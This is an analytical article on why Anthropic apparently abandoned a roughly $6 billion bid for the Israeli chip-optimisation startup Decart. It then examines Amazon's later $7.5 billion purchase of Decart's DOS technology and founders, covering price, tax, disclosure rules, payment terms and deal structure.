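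Parts of this account fit what was already known. In August, Bloomberg's source expected the team to join Anthropic's inference and performance organisation. Engineers who tune Claude daily would be easier to manage close to the people who build it. Anthropic also had no development centre in Israel for them to join. Globes had reported a week earlier that Anthropic planned to expand its marketing and sales there, not development.

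A demand that everyone work in California is hard to reconcile with the Israeli reports from August. Calcalist had written that Decart would become Anthropic's first Israeli development centre, and Tal Shahaf of Ynet had reported that a promise from Anthropic won the founders over. If Anthropic did want everyone in California, either those reports were wrong or its position changed during the talks. The second is quite possible. The companies could have agreed in August to "build on the team in Israel" and discovered while drafting employment contracts in September that they meant different things by it.

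The sources also had an interest in this version, because Decart needed another buyer and would look much better if it had rejected Anthropic's terms than if Anthropic had left after examining its software. Globes presents the account as a reason to doubt that Anthropic withdrew voluntarily, but Anthropic could have insisted on the move and then ended the talks itself after the founders refused.

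Moving the intellectual property would have been expensive. Israel generally taxes a company that transfers its intellectual property abroad as if the company had sold it. If nearly all of the $6 billion price reflected that property, tax at the ordinary 23 percent corporate rate would come to about $1.4 billion. Tax relief for technology companies might have reduced this, and a buyer could also have left the property in Israel and licensed it. Still, a bill of that size could turn a disagreement about offices into one about price, and the companies would have discovered it during tax due diligence.

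### A fault in the technology or the company

Calcalist thought a financial problem was unlikely, because a three-year-old company with about 100 employees and annual revenue of several tens of millions of dollars has little room for creative accounting. That seems right, since Anthropic was never going to earn back $6 billion from Decart's existing sales, and even a large error in the revenue figure would have changed little. The argument does not cover contracts or ownership of the code, where a single clause could matter a great deal.

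It considered disappointment with the technology more likely, suggesting that DOS might have worked less well across different makes of chip than Decart claimed, or that its gains might have weakened at very large scale. Both explanations are plausible, since Decart's best published results were for its own video models on Trainium.

CTech, Calcalist's English-language site, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. It argued that the companies would be unlikely to discuss further cooperation if Anthropic had rejected the technology, so Anthropic may have decided that it did not need to own Decart. This argument has some force, because a buyer that found the benchmarks to be false, or the code to belong to someone else, would be unlikely to want to license the technology. But one unnamed person saying that the companies "may" cooperate is weak evidence, and people often say such things to make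 the end of a negotiation less embarrassing.

i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026) reports that Amazon later decided to pay that amount. This is also evidence against a fundamental fault, since Amazon had worked with Decart for at least a year and presumably did its own checks. Amazon's decision doesn't rule out weak results on Nvidia GPUs or TPUs, which would have mattered much less to Amazon than to Anthropic.

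### Too little gain over Anthropic's own software

Anthropic may have found that DOS worked but didn't improve enough on what its engineers already had. Calcalist suggested that Anthropic decided it could develop something similar after studying the technology closely. Globes raised the same possibility and added that Anthropic might have found similar companies at lower prices.

This explanation doesn't require a hidden fault or a quarrel. It also fits the timing well, because Anthropic could only learn the size of the gain by testing DOS on its own work. Anthropic was already hiring engineers to make Claude run faster, and it had AI tools that could do part of the job. At its summer rate of spending, Anthropic would have needed a gain of about 11 percent on half its computing for three years to recoup $6 billion. A test that showed a 5 percent gain, though respectable, would have ended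 the financial case.

But Anthropic would have taken a legal risk by copying what it had seen. Companies normally sign a confidentiality agreement before due diligence, and Decart could have sued if its methods turned up in Anthropic's software. Some agreements contain a "residuals" clause, which lets the buyer's staff use whatever they remember. Nobody has reported the terms of any agreement between the two companies. It would have been safer for the engineers who ran the tests to measure the speed of DOS without reading its code. Anthropic could then have learned how much improvement was possible and had a separate team look for ways to achieve it.

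The main counterargument is that Anthropic was short of computing power in 2026, and if its own engineers took a year longer to reach the same result, it would miss a year of savings. Anthropic knew about its engineers and plans before it made an offer, so having an in-house team cannot by itself explain a change of mind. The tests would also have had to show a smaller gain than Anthropic expected.

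### The price

The reported price was about 50 percent above Decart's May valuation. The Next Web argued that paying such a premium weeks before a listing would be hard to defend to new shareholders. It also noted that a commercial agreement for the software would be a cheaper way to pursue the same idea. Globes suggested that Decart's business may have been too small, but pointed out that buyers usually make this kind of purchase for exceptional technology.

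Anthropic knew about the premium from the start, though. It had agreed to it in principle before examining Decart in detail, and by mid-August anyone could calculate it from newspaper reports. If the price seemed acceptable in August and too high in September, something else must have changed.

Spending $6 billion on startups also had a precedent among AI companies. Pau and Muppidi reported in *Anthropic Gets Ready to Go Startup Shopping* that OpenAI had spent roughly $6.4 billion in stock on three startups in 16 months. Anthropic, then valued at $170 billion, had told investment bankers that it was preparing to make more acquisitions. By summer 2026 it was worth more than five times as much, so it could afford a purchase of this size far more easily.

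Nobody has reported a lower offer from Anthropic, although a buyer that objects only to the price normally asks for a discount before withdrawing. Anthropic was in a good position to get one. Decart had already turned away from Nvidia, and according to Globes, people in the market doubted that Nvidia could return with the sum Decart wanted, since Nvidia had just agreed to buy the AI company Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. i24NEWS later reported that Nvidia declined to reopen the talks.

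One explanation is that the most Anthropic could justify paying was less than Decart could accept. If the tests showed a 5 percent gain on half of Anthropic's computing, the company would save about $940 million a year at its third-quarter rate of spending, or $2.8 billion over three years. To break even over that period, Anthropic would have needed to cut its offer by more than half, to well below the valuation of almost $4 billion at which investors had bought shares in May. The founders could hardly have recommended such an offer to those investors. In that case, saying that the price was too high would be the same as saying that the gain was too small.

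The two sides could also have disagreed about how to value the shares Anthropic was offering. Such a disagreement could have been worth billions of dollars even if the headline figure stayed at $6 billion. It would have fitted Bloomberg's account, but no source has reported one.

### The founders' commitment and Qatar

Calcalist also wondered whether Dean Leitersdorf's reasons for wanting the deal suited Anthropic. He was 27, had talked of building a company the size of Google or Meta, and might have been more interested in Anthropic's shares and in bringing Anthropic to Israel than in spending years on its inference software. Calcalist called him Decart's technological brain, so his losing interest would have been a serious problem for Anthropic.

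The concern is reasonable, particularly given his public enthusiasm for live video that summer. Buyers typically address it by making part of the price conditional on the founders staying. If the three founders held equal stakes and Anthropic had released half of each one's $1.28 billion over four years, each would have received $160 million for every year he remained. Such terms don't guarantee enthusiasm, but they make an early departure unlikely. The worry could have ended the talks if the founders refused such terms, but Calcalist had no source for that.

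Calcalist also suggested that Qatar's significant investment in Anthropic made buying an Israeli company politically difficult, though it put this among the more speculative explanations. Anthropic already knew who its investors were when the talks began, and it was expanding its sales operation in Israel at the same time. There is no report that Qatar objected or had the power to stop an acquisition.

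### The stock-market listing

Several outlets linked the withdrawal to Anthropic's plan to go public. JRJ, which made the fullest argument, said that leaving cost Anthropic almost no cash, while signing an expensive deal at a sensitive moment might have damaged its credibility because investors would examine the prospectus closely. Decart's unsteady revenue would have made the premium harder to explain. Calcalist pointed out that even Elon Musk waited until SpaceX had listed before buying Cursor.

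The difficulty is again that Anthropic knew about the listing beforehand, having announced its confidential draft filing on 1 June, ten weeks before the first reports of a sale. The listing can explain a change of mind in September only if the timetable or the bankers' advice changed during the talks. Globes thought the offering might come in September, whereas Reuters, in The Standard, expected marketing to begin in mid-October at the earliest. Anthropic was still amending its filing on 17 November, the date of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

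One practical worry would have been a duty to publish Decart's accounts. Rule 3-05 of Regulation S-X, part of the US rules on company accounts, requires a company to file audited accounts for a business it buys if the purchase is large enough. In the version that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020, the duty begins when the purchase scores above 20 percent on any of three tests. A score of up to 40 percent requires one year of audited accounts, and a higher score requires two. The tests are:

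- Investment: the price divided by the buyer's stock-market value, or by its total assets at the end of its last financial year if it has no market value.
- Assets: the target's total assets divided by the buyer's.
- Income: the target's pre-tax profit or loss divided by the buyer's. Where both have substantial revenue, the target's share of revenue must exceed the threshold too.

Decart would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold on assets. It had raised about $450 million in total, while Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 alone. On income, Decart's revenue of tens of millions of dollars was tiny compared with Anthropic's annualised $9 billion at the end of 2025.

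The purchase is less clearly under 20 percent on the investment test. Because Anthropic had no stock-market value, the test would have compared the $6 billion price with its total assets at the end of 2025. The price would have exceeded 20 percent of those assets if they were below $30 billion, which is possible. It was 0.6 percent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, but that valuation came from a private funding round and can't be used in the test. Mowshowitz, reading the October prospectus, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, and $6 billion is less than 5 percent of that. But much of the money arrived in 2026, including $65 billion in May, so the figure doesn't establish Anthropic's total assets at the end of 2025.

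If Anthropic had signed a contract in September 2026, an exception would probably have let it leave Decart's accounts out of its prospectus anyway. A prospectus can omit the target's accounts if the purchase is not yet complete, or was completed no more than 74 days earlier, as long as the purchase scores no higher than 50 percent. The Decart purchase would have exceeded 50 percent only if Anthropic's assets at the end of 2025 were below $12 billion, which is unlikely so soon after it raised $13 billion. Anthropic might still have had to publish Decart's accounts after completing the purchase.

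Dilution, the reduction in existing shareholders' percentage stakes when a company issues new shares, would also have been small. If Anthropic had paid the whole price in shares at its May valuation, the calculation is:

Dilution = 6 ÷ (965 + 6) = 0.62 percent

The acquisition would have reduced a 1 percent stake in Anthropic to 0.994 percent. The dilution would have been 0.59 percent if Anthropic had paid $300 million of the price in cash, and about 0.3 percent at a valuation of $2 trillion. The listing would have diluted shareholders far more. Bloomberg's sources, as carried by Al-Eqtisadiah, said Anthropic wanted to raise at least as much as SpaceX, which had raised $75 billion. Issuing that much in new shares at a $2 trillion valuation would dilute existing holders by 3.6 percent.

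The effect on reported profit could have been more noticeable. After an acquisition, accountants assign part of the price to the target's software and charge it as an expense over its useful life. If they had valued DOS at $2 billion and expected it to last four years, Anthropic would have reported an extra expense of $125 million a quarter, about 13 percent of its $974 million operating profit in the second quarter. Shares that the founders had to earn by staying would normally have counted as pay, adding to the expense. Investors often look past such charges, but a company trying to show that it could make a profit would still have preferred to avoid them. The savings from DOS would also have taken longer to appear in the accounts than the expense.

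Globes also reported market talk that Anthropic was worried about a fall in its share price after shareholders sold when a "lock-up period" began. This account is confused, because a lock-up prevents existing shareholders from selling for some months after a listing, and Anthropic's shares did not yet trade on a stock market. Globes may have meant private sales. If the price in those sales was falling, Decart's owners would have had reason to ask for more shares, and Anthropic to refuse.

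Waiting would have solved that problem, because the stock market would have priced the shares within a few months. Globes suggests that both sides may have decided for this reason to reconsider the purchase after the listing. This is a good reason to postpone a deal paid for mostly in shares, but Bloomberg's sources described a decision not to buy Decart. They mentioned future cooperation but not a second bid.

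## The sale to Amazon

According to Itai Zehorai's Forbes Israel article *Two Years After Being Chosen for 30Under30* (2026, in Hebrew), Decart tried to revive its talks with Nvidia after Anthropic withdrew. The founders had turned Nvidia down that summer and now had no competing offer. i24NEWS reported that Nvidia declined.

Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, is a weak explanation on its own, because Nvidia made a profit of $31.9 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025 and could have paid for both companies. Nvidia has not given a reason. It may not have wanted to absorb two companies at once, or it may have wondered what Anthropic had found.

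### Two months of talks

Globes reported on 23 November that Amazon's negotiations with Decart had taken two months, so they would have begun in late September, about two weeks after Anthropic left. The talks became public on 11 October, when the Wall Street Journal reported a price of about $7 billion. According to the Journal, a deal could come soon if the talks held and no other buyer stepped in (Dina, 2026, *Amazon in talks to buy AI chip software startup Decart*). Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion* (2026), and neither company commented.

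Amazon was discussing a price about $1 billion higher than Anthropic's offer, although a company that has just lost a buyer usually has to accept less. This is probably partly because Amazon already knew the software. The Journal reported that Amazon's cloud division had offered Decart early access to Trainium in 2025, after meeting the founders, so Amazon's engineers had watched DOS run on their own chips for about a year. Anthropic may not have seen it work on Claude until due diligence, if at all. The two prices are also hard to compare because they cover different assets and forms of payment.

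Faisal (2026), in *Amazon Nears $7.5 Billion Deal for AI Startup Decart*, summarises the last reports before the announcement. The Financial Times and The Information both put the deal at $7.5 billion on 21 November. Calcalist had reported earlier that week that changes to the deal's legal structure were slowing the talks, but nobody has said what those changes were. The Journal had described a purchase of Decart, and Amazon ended up buying only its technology, so the companies may have switched during the talks. They reportedly signed on the evening of 22 November, and Amazon announced the deal the next day.

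### What Amazon takes and what it leaves

Amazon's announcement covers the technology behind DOS, the three founders, and their team of researchers and engineers. Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's AI models and chips, said in the statement, "Every leap forward in AI starts with getting more out of every chip" (KIRO 7, *Amazon signs deal reportedly worth $7.5 billion for Decart technology*, 2026). Amazon expects the technology to let its customers train and run models faster and at lower cost.

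A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the price was about $7.5 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn* that the same person said Amazon was not buying Decart's AI models. The excluded models include the two newest, Lucy 2.5 and Oasis 3, according to Deutscher.

Neither company has explained what will happen to those models. Decart could keep selling them, but without its founders and most of the people who built them. It would also need Amazon's permission to keep using DOS, on which both products run. It might sell the models to someone else or shut them down.

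The cloud providers and AI labs that license DOS also face uncertainty, since some of them probably compete with Amazon. Globes reports that Amazon will use the technology to improve Trainium and an older family of Amazon chips, Inferentia, which runs trained models. Amazon has not promised to keep developing DOS for Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, and has little commercial reason to.

The sale is a sharp change of direction for Dean Leitersdorf, who in July couldn't imagine working in any market but live video. By November he had agreed to spend five years on software for Amazon's chips. Zehorai recalls Leitersdorf complaining in an earlier interview that Google and Facebook were hiring Israel's cleverest people to stop them from founding startups. He now says that Amazon gives his team the scale, customers and infrastructure to move faster than it could alone.

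According to Globes, Nafea Bshara of Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip division, is leading the purchase. Bshara had publicly vouched for Decart's 80 percent utilisation figure in May, so he knew the software, but his support for the deal was not disinterested.

Annapurna was itself an Israeli startup until Amazon bought it about ten years ago for $375 million, and it still develops chips in Israel. Sources close to Decart claimed that the founders refused Anthropic's request to move the team to San Francisco. Amazon could more easily let the team stay in Israel, but neither Amazon nor Decart has said where it will work.

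The deal has not closed. Anadolu's *Amazon Is Buying Decart's AI Optimisation Technology* (in Turkish) reports that completion depends on the usual conditions, including regulatory approval. US law requires companies to notify the competition authorities of most purchases this large and normally to wait 30 days before completing them. If Amazon filed on the day of the announcement, the wait would end around 23 December, unless the authorities asked for more information. By early December, neither company had announced clearance.

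### Conflicting accounts of the payment

Globes reports that Amazon is paying in shares and that the payment depends on meeting targets over five years. But the same article calculates the founders' tax bill as if Amazon were paying entirely in cash. Zehorai cites reports of cash and shares in several instalments. According to Faisal, Calcalist gave the most detail, reporting a price of more than $7 billion in cash, stock and deferred payments, plus performance bonuses that could lift the total to nearly $7.5 billion.

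In Calcalist's version, Amazon will pay at most $7.5 billion, and less than $500 million of that depends on results, whereas in Globes's version all of it does. Calcalist's version is easier to believe, because Decart's outside investors would have had little reason to let their whole return depend on five years of other people's work at Amazon. Both newspapers could be partly right if Amazon pays the investors early and the founders late, but nobody has reported that.

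The reports agree that the founders must stay for five years. Globes says they will receive most of their money in the later years, and Calcalist says they also promised not to start a competing business.

Globes calculates that the founders will share $4.8 billion, or 64 percent of $7.5 billion. It gives the average as $1.5 billion each, though $4.8 billion split three ways is $1.6 billion. Founders and employees together hold about 70 percent of the shares, so employees would get about $450 million and outside investors about $2.25 billion. On these figures, investors who bought in May at a valuation of nearly $4 billion would almost double their money in six months. This assumes that Amazon's money reaches shareholders in proportion to their holdings. If Amazon pays part of it to employees for staying, investors will get less.

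The delay also makes the founders' share worth less than $4.8 billion today. Suppose Amazon paid them 10 percent at the end of each of the first two years, 20 percent at the end of the third, and 30 percent at the end of each of the last two. With money a year away worth 10 percent less than money now (dividing by 1.1 for each year of waiting), the value today would be:

$4.8 billion × (0.1 ÷ 1.1 + 0.1 ÷ 1.1² + 0.2 ÷ 1.1³ + 0.3 ÷ 1.1⁴ + 0.3 ÷ 1.1⁵) = $3.4 billion

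The founders' 64 percent share of Anthropic's $6 billion bid would have been $3.8 billion. Amazon's higher headline price could therefore be worth less to them, although Anthropic would probably also have made them wait for part of their money. The calculation assumes payments fixed in dollars. If Amazon promised a fixed number of shares, the value of those payments would depend on its share price.

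| | Anthropic's offer | Amazon's deal |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | AI lab that rents most of its chips | cloud company that designs its own chips |
| Assets | apparently the whole company | DOS, the founders, researchers and engineers, but not the AI models |
| Price | about $6 billion (Bloomberg) or $7 billion (Calcalist) | about $7.5 billion (Bloomberg) |
| Payment | mostly Anthropic shares, with a few hundred million dollars in cash (Globes) | shares tied to five-year targets (Globes), or cash and shares in instalments (Zehorai) |
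| Conditions | due diligence, and reportedly a move to San Francisco | regulatory approval, and five years' service from the founders |
| Status | agreement in principle; Anthropic withdrew by 7 September | signed; awaiting clearance |

### What Anthropic's shares would have been worth

The gain Decart's owners had hoped for depended on Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November, four days before Amazon's announcement. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, and that the price closed 17 percent higher on the first day, valuing Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. Terrats's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the shares fell below $83 within a week. Fortune reported that they had recovered to about 45 percent above the offer price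 by 4 December.

The value of Anthropic's bid today depends on the price at which it would have converted $6 billion into shares, which nobody has reported. Anthropic might have used the $965 billion valuation from its May funding round or the $2 trillion that people in the market expected from the listing, and these two assumptions give a reasonable range for the bid's value.

A first-day price of about $97 and a value of $1.75 trillion imply about 18 billion shares, or about 17 billion without the 980 million in the offering. If Anthropic issued no other shares after May, its May valuation is about $57 a share and a $2 trillion valuation is about $117. Decart's owners would have received about 106 million shares at the May valuation or 51 million at $2 trillion.

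| Anthropic's share price | Value if converted at $965 billion | Value if converted at $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $8.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| About $97 (first-day close) | $10.3 billion | $5.0 billion |
| About $120 (4 December) | $12.8 billion | $6.2 billion |

Anthropic's offer would have been worth more than Amazon's $7.5 billion at every price in the table if Anthropic had converted at its May valuation, and less at every price if it had converted at $2 trillion. On 4 December, the two offers would have been equal at a conversion valuation of about $1.64 trillion. At the $83 offer price, they would have been equal at $1.13 trillion.

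Anthropic is unlikely to have agreed to, or insisted on, a valuation of $2 trillion in August, when private trades valued it at about $1 trillion. Decart's owners therefore probably lost money on paper when Anthropic withdrew. However, they could not have sold so soon after the listing, and the shares had already swung by more than 40 percent in two weeks.

By the same numbers, the withdrawal seems to have favored Anthropic's other shareholders. If Anthropic had converted at the May valuation, they would have given up stock worth $12.8 billion in early December for software and engineers that Anthropic had valued at $6 billion.

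### Why the software may be worth more to Amazon

Anthropic could have used DOS only on its own work, but Amazon can use it to improve chips that it rents to many customers. The earlier break-even formula shows how much this matters. Suppose again that DOS improves half the work, and that the benefit lasts for the five years the founders have promised to stay. To save $7.5 billion, DOS would need these gains:

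- 1.43 if Trainium customers spend $10 billion a year
- 1.18 if they spend $20 billion
- 1.08 if they spend $40 billion

The lowest amount is roughly what Anthropic alone has promised Amazon, an average of $10 billion a year over ten years. A modest improvement that would not justify the purchase for one customer can therefore pay for itself across several. This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit to Amazon, because engineers have to tune part of the software again for each customer's model. But some of the work, such as a better compiler, helps everyone who uses the chip.

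Demand for those chips is rising quickly. *Amazon Buys Decart's DOS Optimisation Stack* (Lu, 2026, in Chinese), an article for the business news outlet Yicai, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Uber as customers of Amazon's chip business. The list also covers Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, so not every company on it necessarily uses Trainium. Amazon disclosed that customers' revenue commitments for Trainium grew more than twentyfold in the year to the third quarter.

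Amazon also needs less from DOS than Anthropic did, since good results on Trainium alone would be enough. Amazon can change the chip as well as the software, and its engineers are already developing Trainium4. If Decart's team finds that a kernel keeps waiting for data, Amazon can give a later chip more memory or a faster link, while a company that rents its chips can only ask its supplier for those changes.

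The software may also help Amazon win customers from Nvidia. Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist whom Lu interviewed, said that DOS raises utilisation and makes models easier to move, which would help with a long-standing weakness in Amazon's software. Developers have spent years writing programs for Nvidia's CUDA software, and moving them takes time and money. In October Amazon released TorchNeuron, a free tool that lets developers run existing code written in PyTorch, a popular AI framework, on Trainium by changing one setting. DOS could then make that code run fast enough to be worth the move. If Amazon gained one customer this way who spent $2 billion a year, the revenue over five years would exceed what it paid for Decart, though a good part of it would go on chips and electricity.

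Lower costs for customers do not automatically increase Amazon's profit. If a customer has a contract for a fixed number of chips, better software gives the customer more output for the same money. Amazon benefits directly where it sells tokens instead of chips, as in its Bedrock service, because it needs fewer chips to produce the same number of tokens. Elsewhere, it has to earn the money back through higher prices or more customers.

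Anthropic could therefore get some of what it wanted from DOS without paying $6 billion. If Amazon builds Decart's methods into Trainium's standard software, Anthropic's engineers can use them wherever they work better than Anthropic's own. The methods would not help on the TPUs and Nvidia GPUs Anthropic uses, and competitors that use Trainium would get them too. Amazon has not said whether it will charge for the software or which customers will get it first.

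### Whether Anthropic set a ceiling

Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, argued in September that the withdrawal set a limit on what a leading AI lab would pay to own efficiency software instead of getting it by contract. Ashley reasoned that efficiency methods improve so quickly that a buyer spends a large sum on a problem that may soon change.

Amazon's higher price does not directly disprove this, because Amazon is buying mainly as a chip maker. But Amazon also trains its own AI models, and the same executive runs both efforts, so the distinction between chip maker and AI lab is not entirely clear. If Amazon counts as a leading lab, it exceeded the ceiling after 11 weeks.

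The bigger problem is that a single withdrawal can't establish a ceiling on the price of efficiency unless the reason for it is known. Anthropic might still pay $6 billion for better-performing software if it left because the tests showed too small a gain. If it left because of a dispute over offices or the value of its shares, other labs can't infer anything about that price from its decision.

Any limit on the price would also rise as Anthropic spent more on computing, because a smaller gain would then repay $6 billion. For a company growing this fast, a price that looks too high in September can look reasonable a year later.

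Ashley's worry about speed is well founded, and the terms of Amazon's deal seem to reflect it. Amazon is holding back much of the founders' money for five years, so it is paying for software they have yet to write as well as for the current version of DOS. Ashley suggested that a commercial agreement between Anthropic and Decart would be evidence that Anthropic preferred a contract. None has appeared, and now that Decart is selling DOS to Amazon, Anthropic would have to make any such agreement with Amazon.

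### Buying technology and staff without the company

Technology companies have often acquired a startup's people and technology without buying the company. Amazon did this in 2024 with Adept, which built AI agents, and Covariant, which made AI for robots. In both cases it hired the founders and part of the staff and licensed the technology.

Nvidia's deal with Groq, an American designer of inference chips, is closer in size and subject. In December 2025 Groq gave Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, moved to Nvidia with other senior staff. CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion, almost three times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq three months earlier. Amazon's price is a little under twice Decart's last valuation.

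Groq kept its technology and its cloud service, and appointed a new chief executive. It can license the same designs to others because the licence it granted is non-exclusive. Decart is selling DOS outright, so Amazon will decide who else may use it. That control is worth paying for if the software gives Trainium an advantage over other chips.

It also means that Amazon has to wait for approval, which can take months. Buyers in such deals can usually act within days. A non-exclusive licence often falls outside the American rules on notifying mergers because the seller keeps the asset, and hiring people is not a purchase. Regulators have in any case begun to consider the effect of such deals and not just their legal form. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection, together with a licence, counted as a merger, but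 allowed it.

Amazon still benefits a good deal from not buying the company itself. It avoids the cost of running Lucy and Oasis and doesn't have to close them itself. Old debts, lawsuits and customer contracts generally stay with the seller unless the buyer agrees to take them. Amazon can also direct more of the money to people it wants to keep, whereas an ordinary share purchase would pay every shareholder at the same rate.

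The drawbacks fall mostly on the seller. Employees have to accept new jobs, and customers may have to agree before Decart can transfer their contracts. The proceeds can also be taxed twice, first when the company sells its technology and again when it passes the money to shareholders. If an Israeli company owns DOS and pays the ordinary 23 percent rate on the whole $7.5 billion, it would owe about $1.7 billion in tax before the owners received anything. The founders' 64 percent share would then be about $3.7 billion instead of $4.8 billion. Tax relief or payments made directly to the founders could change that figure considerably.

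Anthropic could have proposed the same kind of deal, but it apparently negotiated for the whole of Decart. By taking only DOS and its engineers, it would have avoided acquiring the video business, but questions would have remained about where the engineers worked and how much faster they could make Claude.
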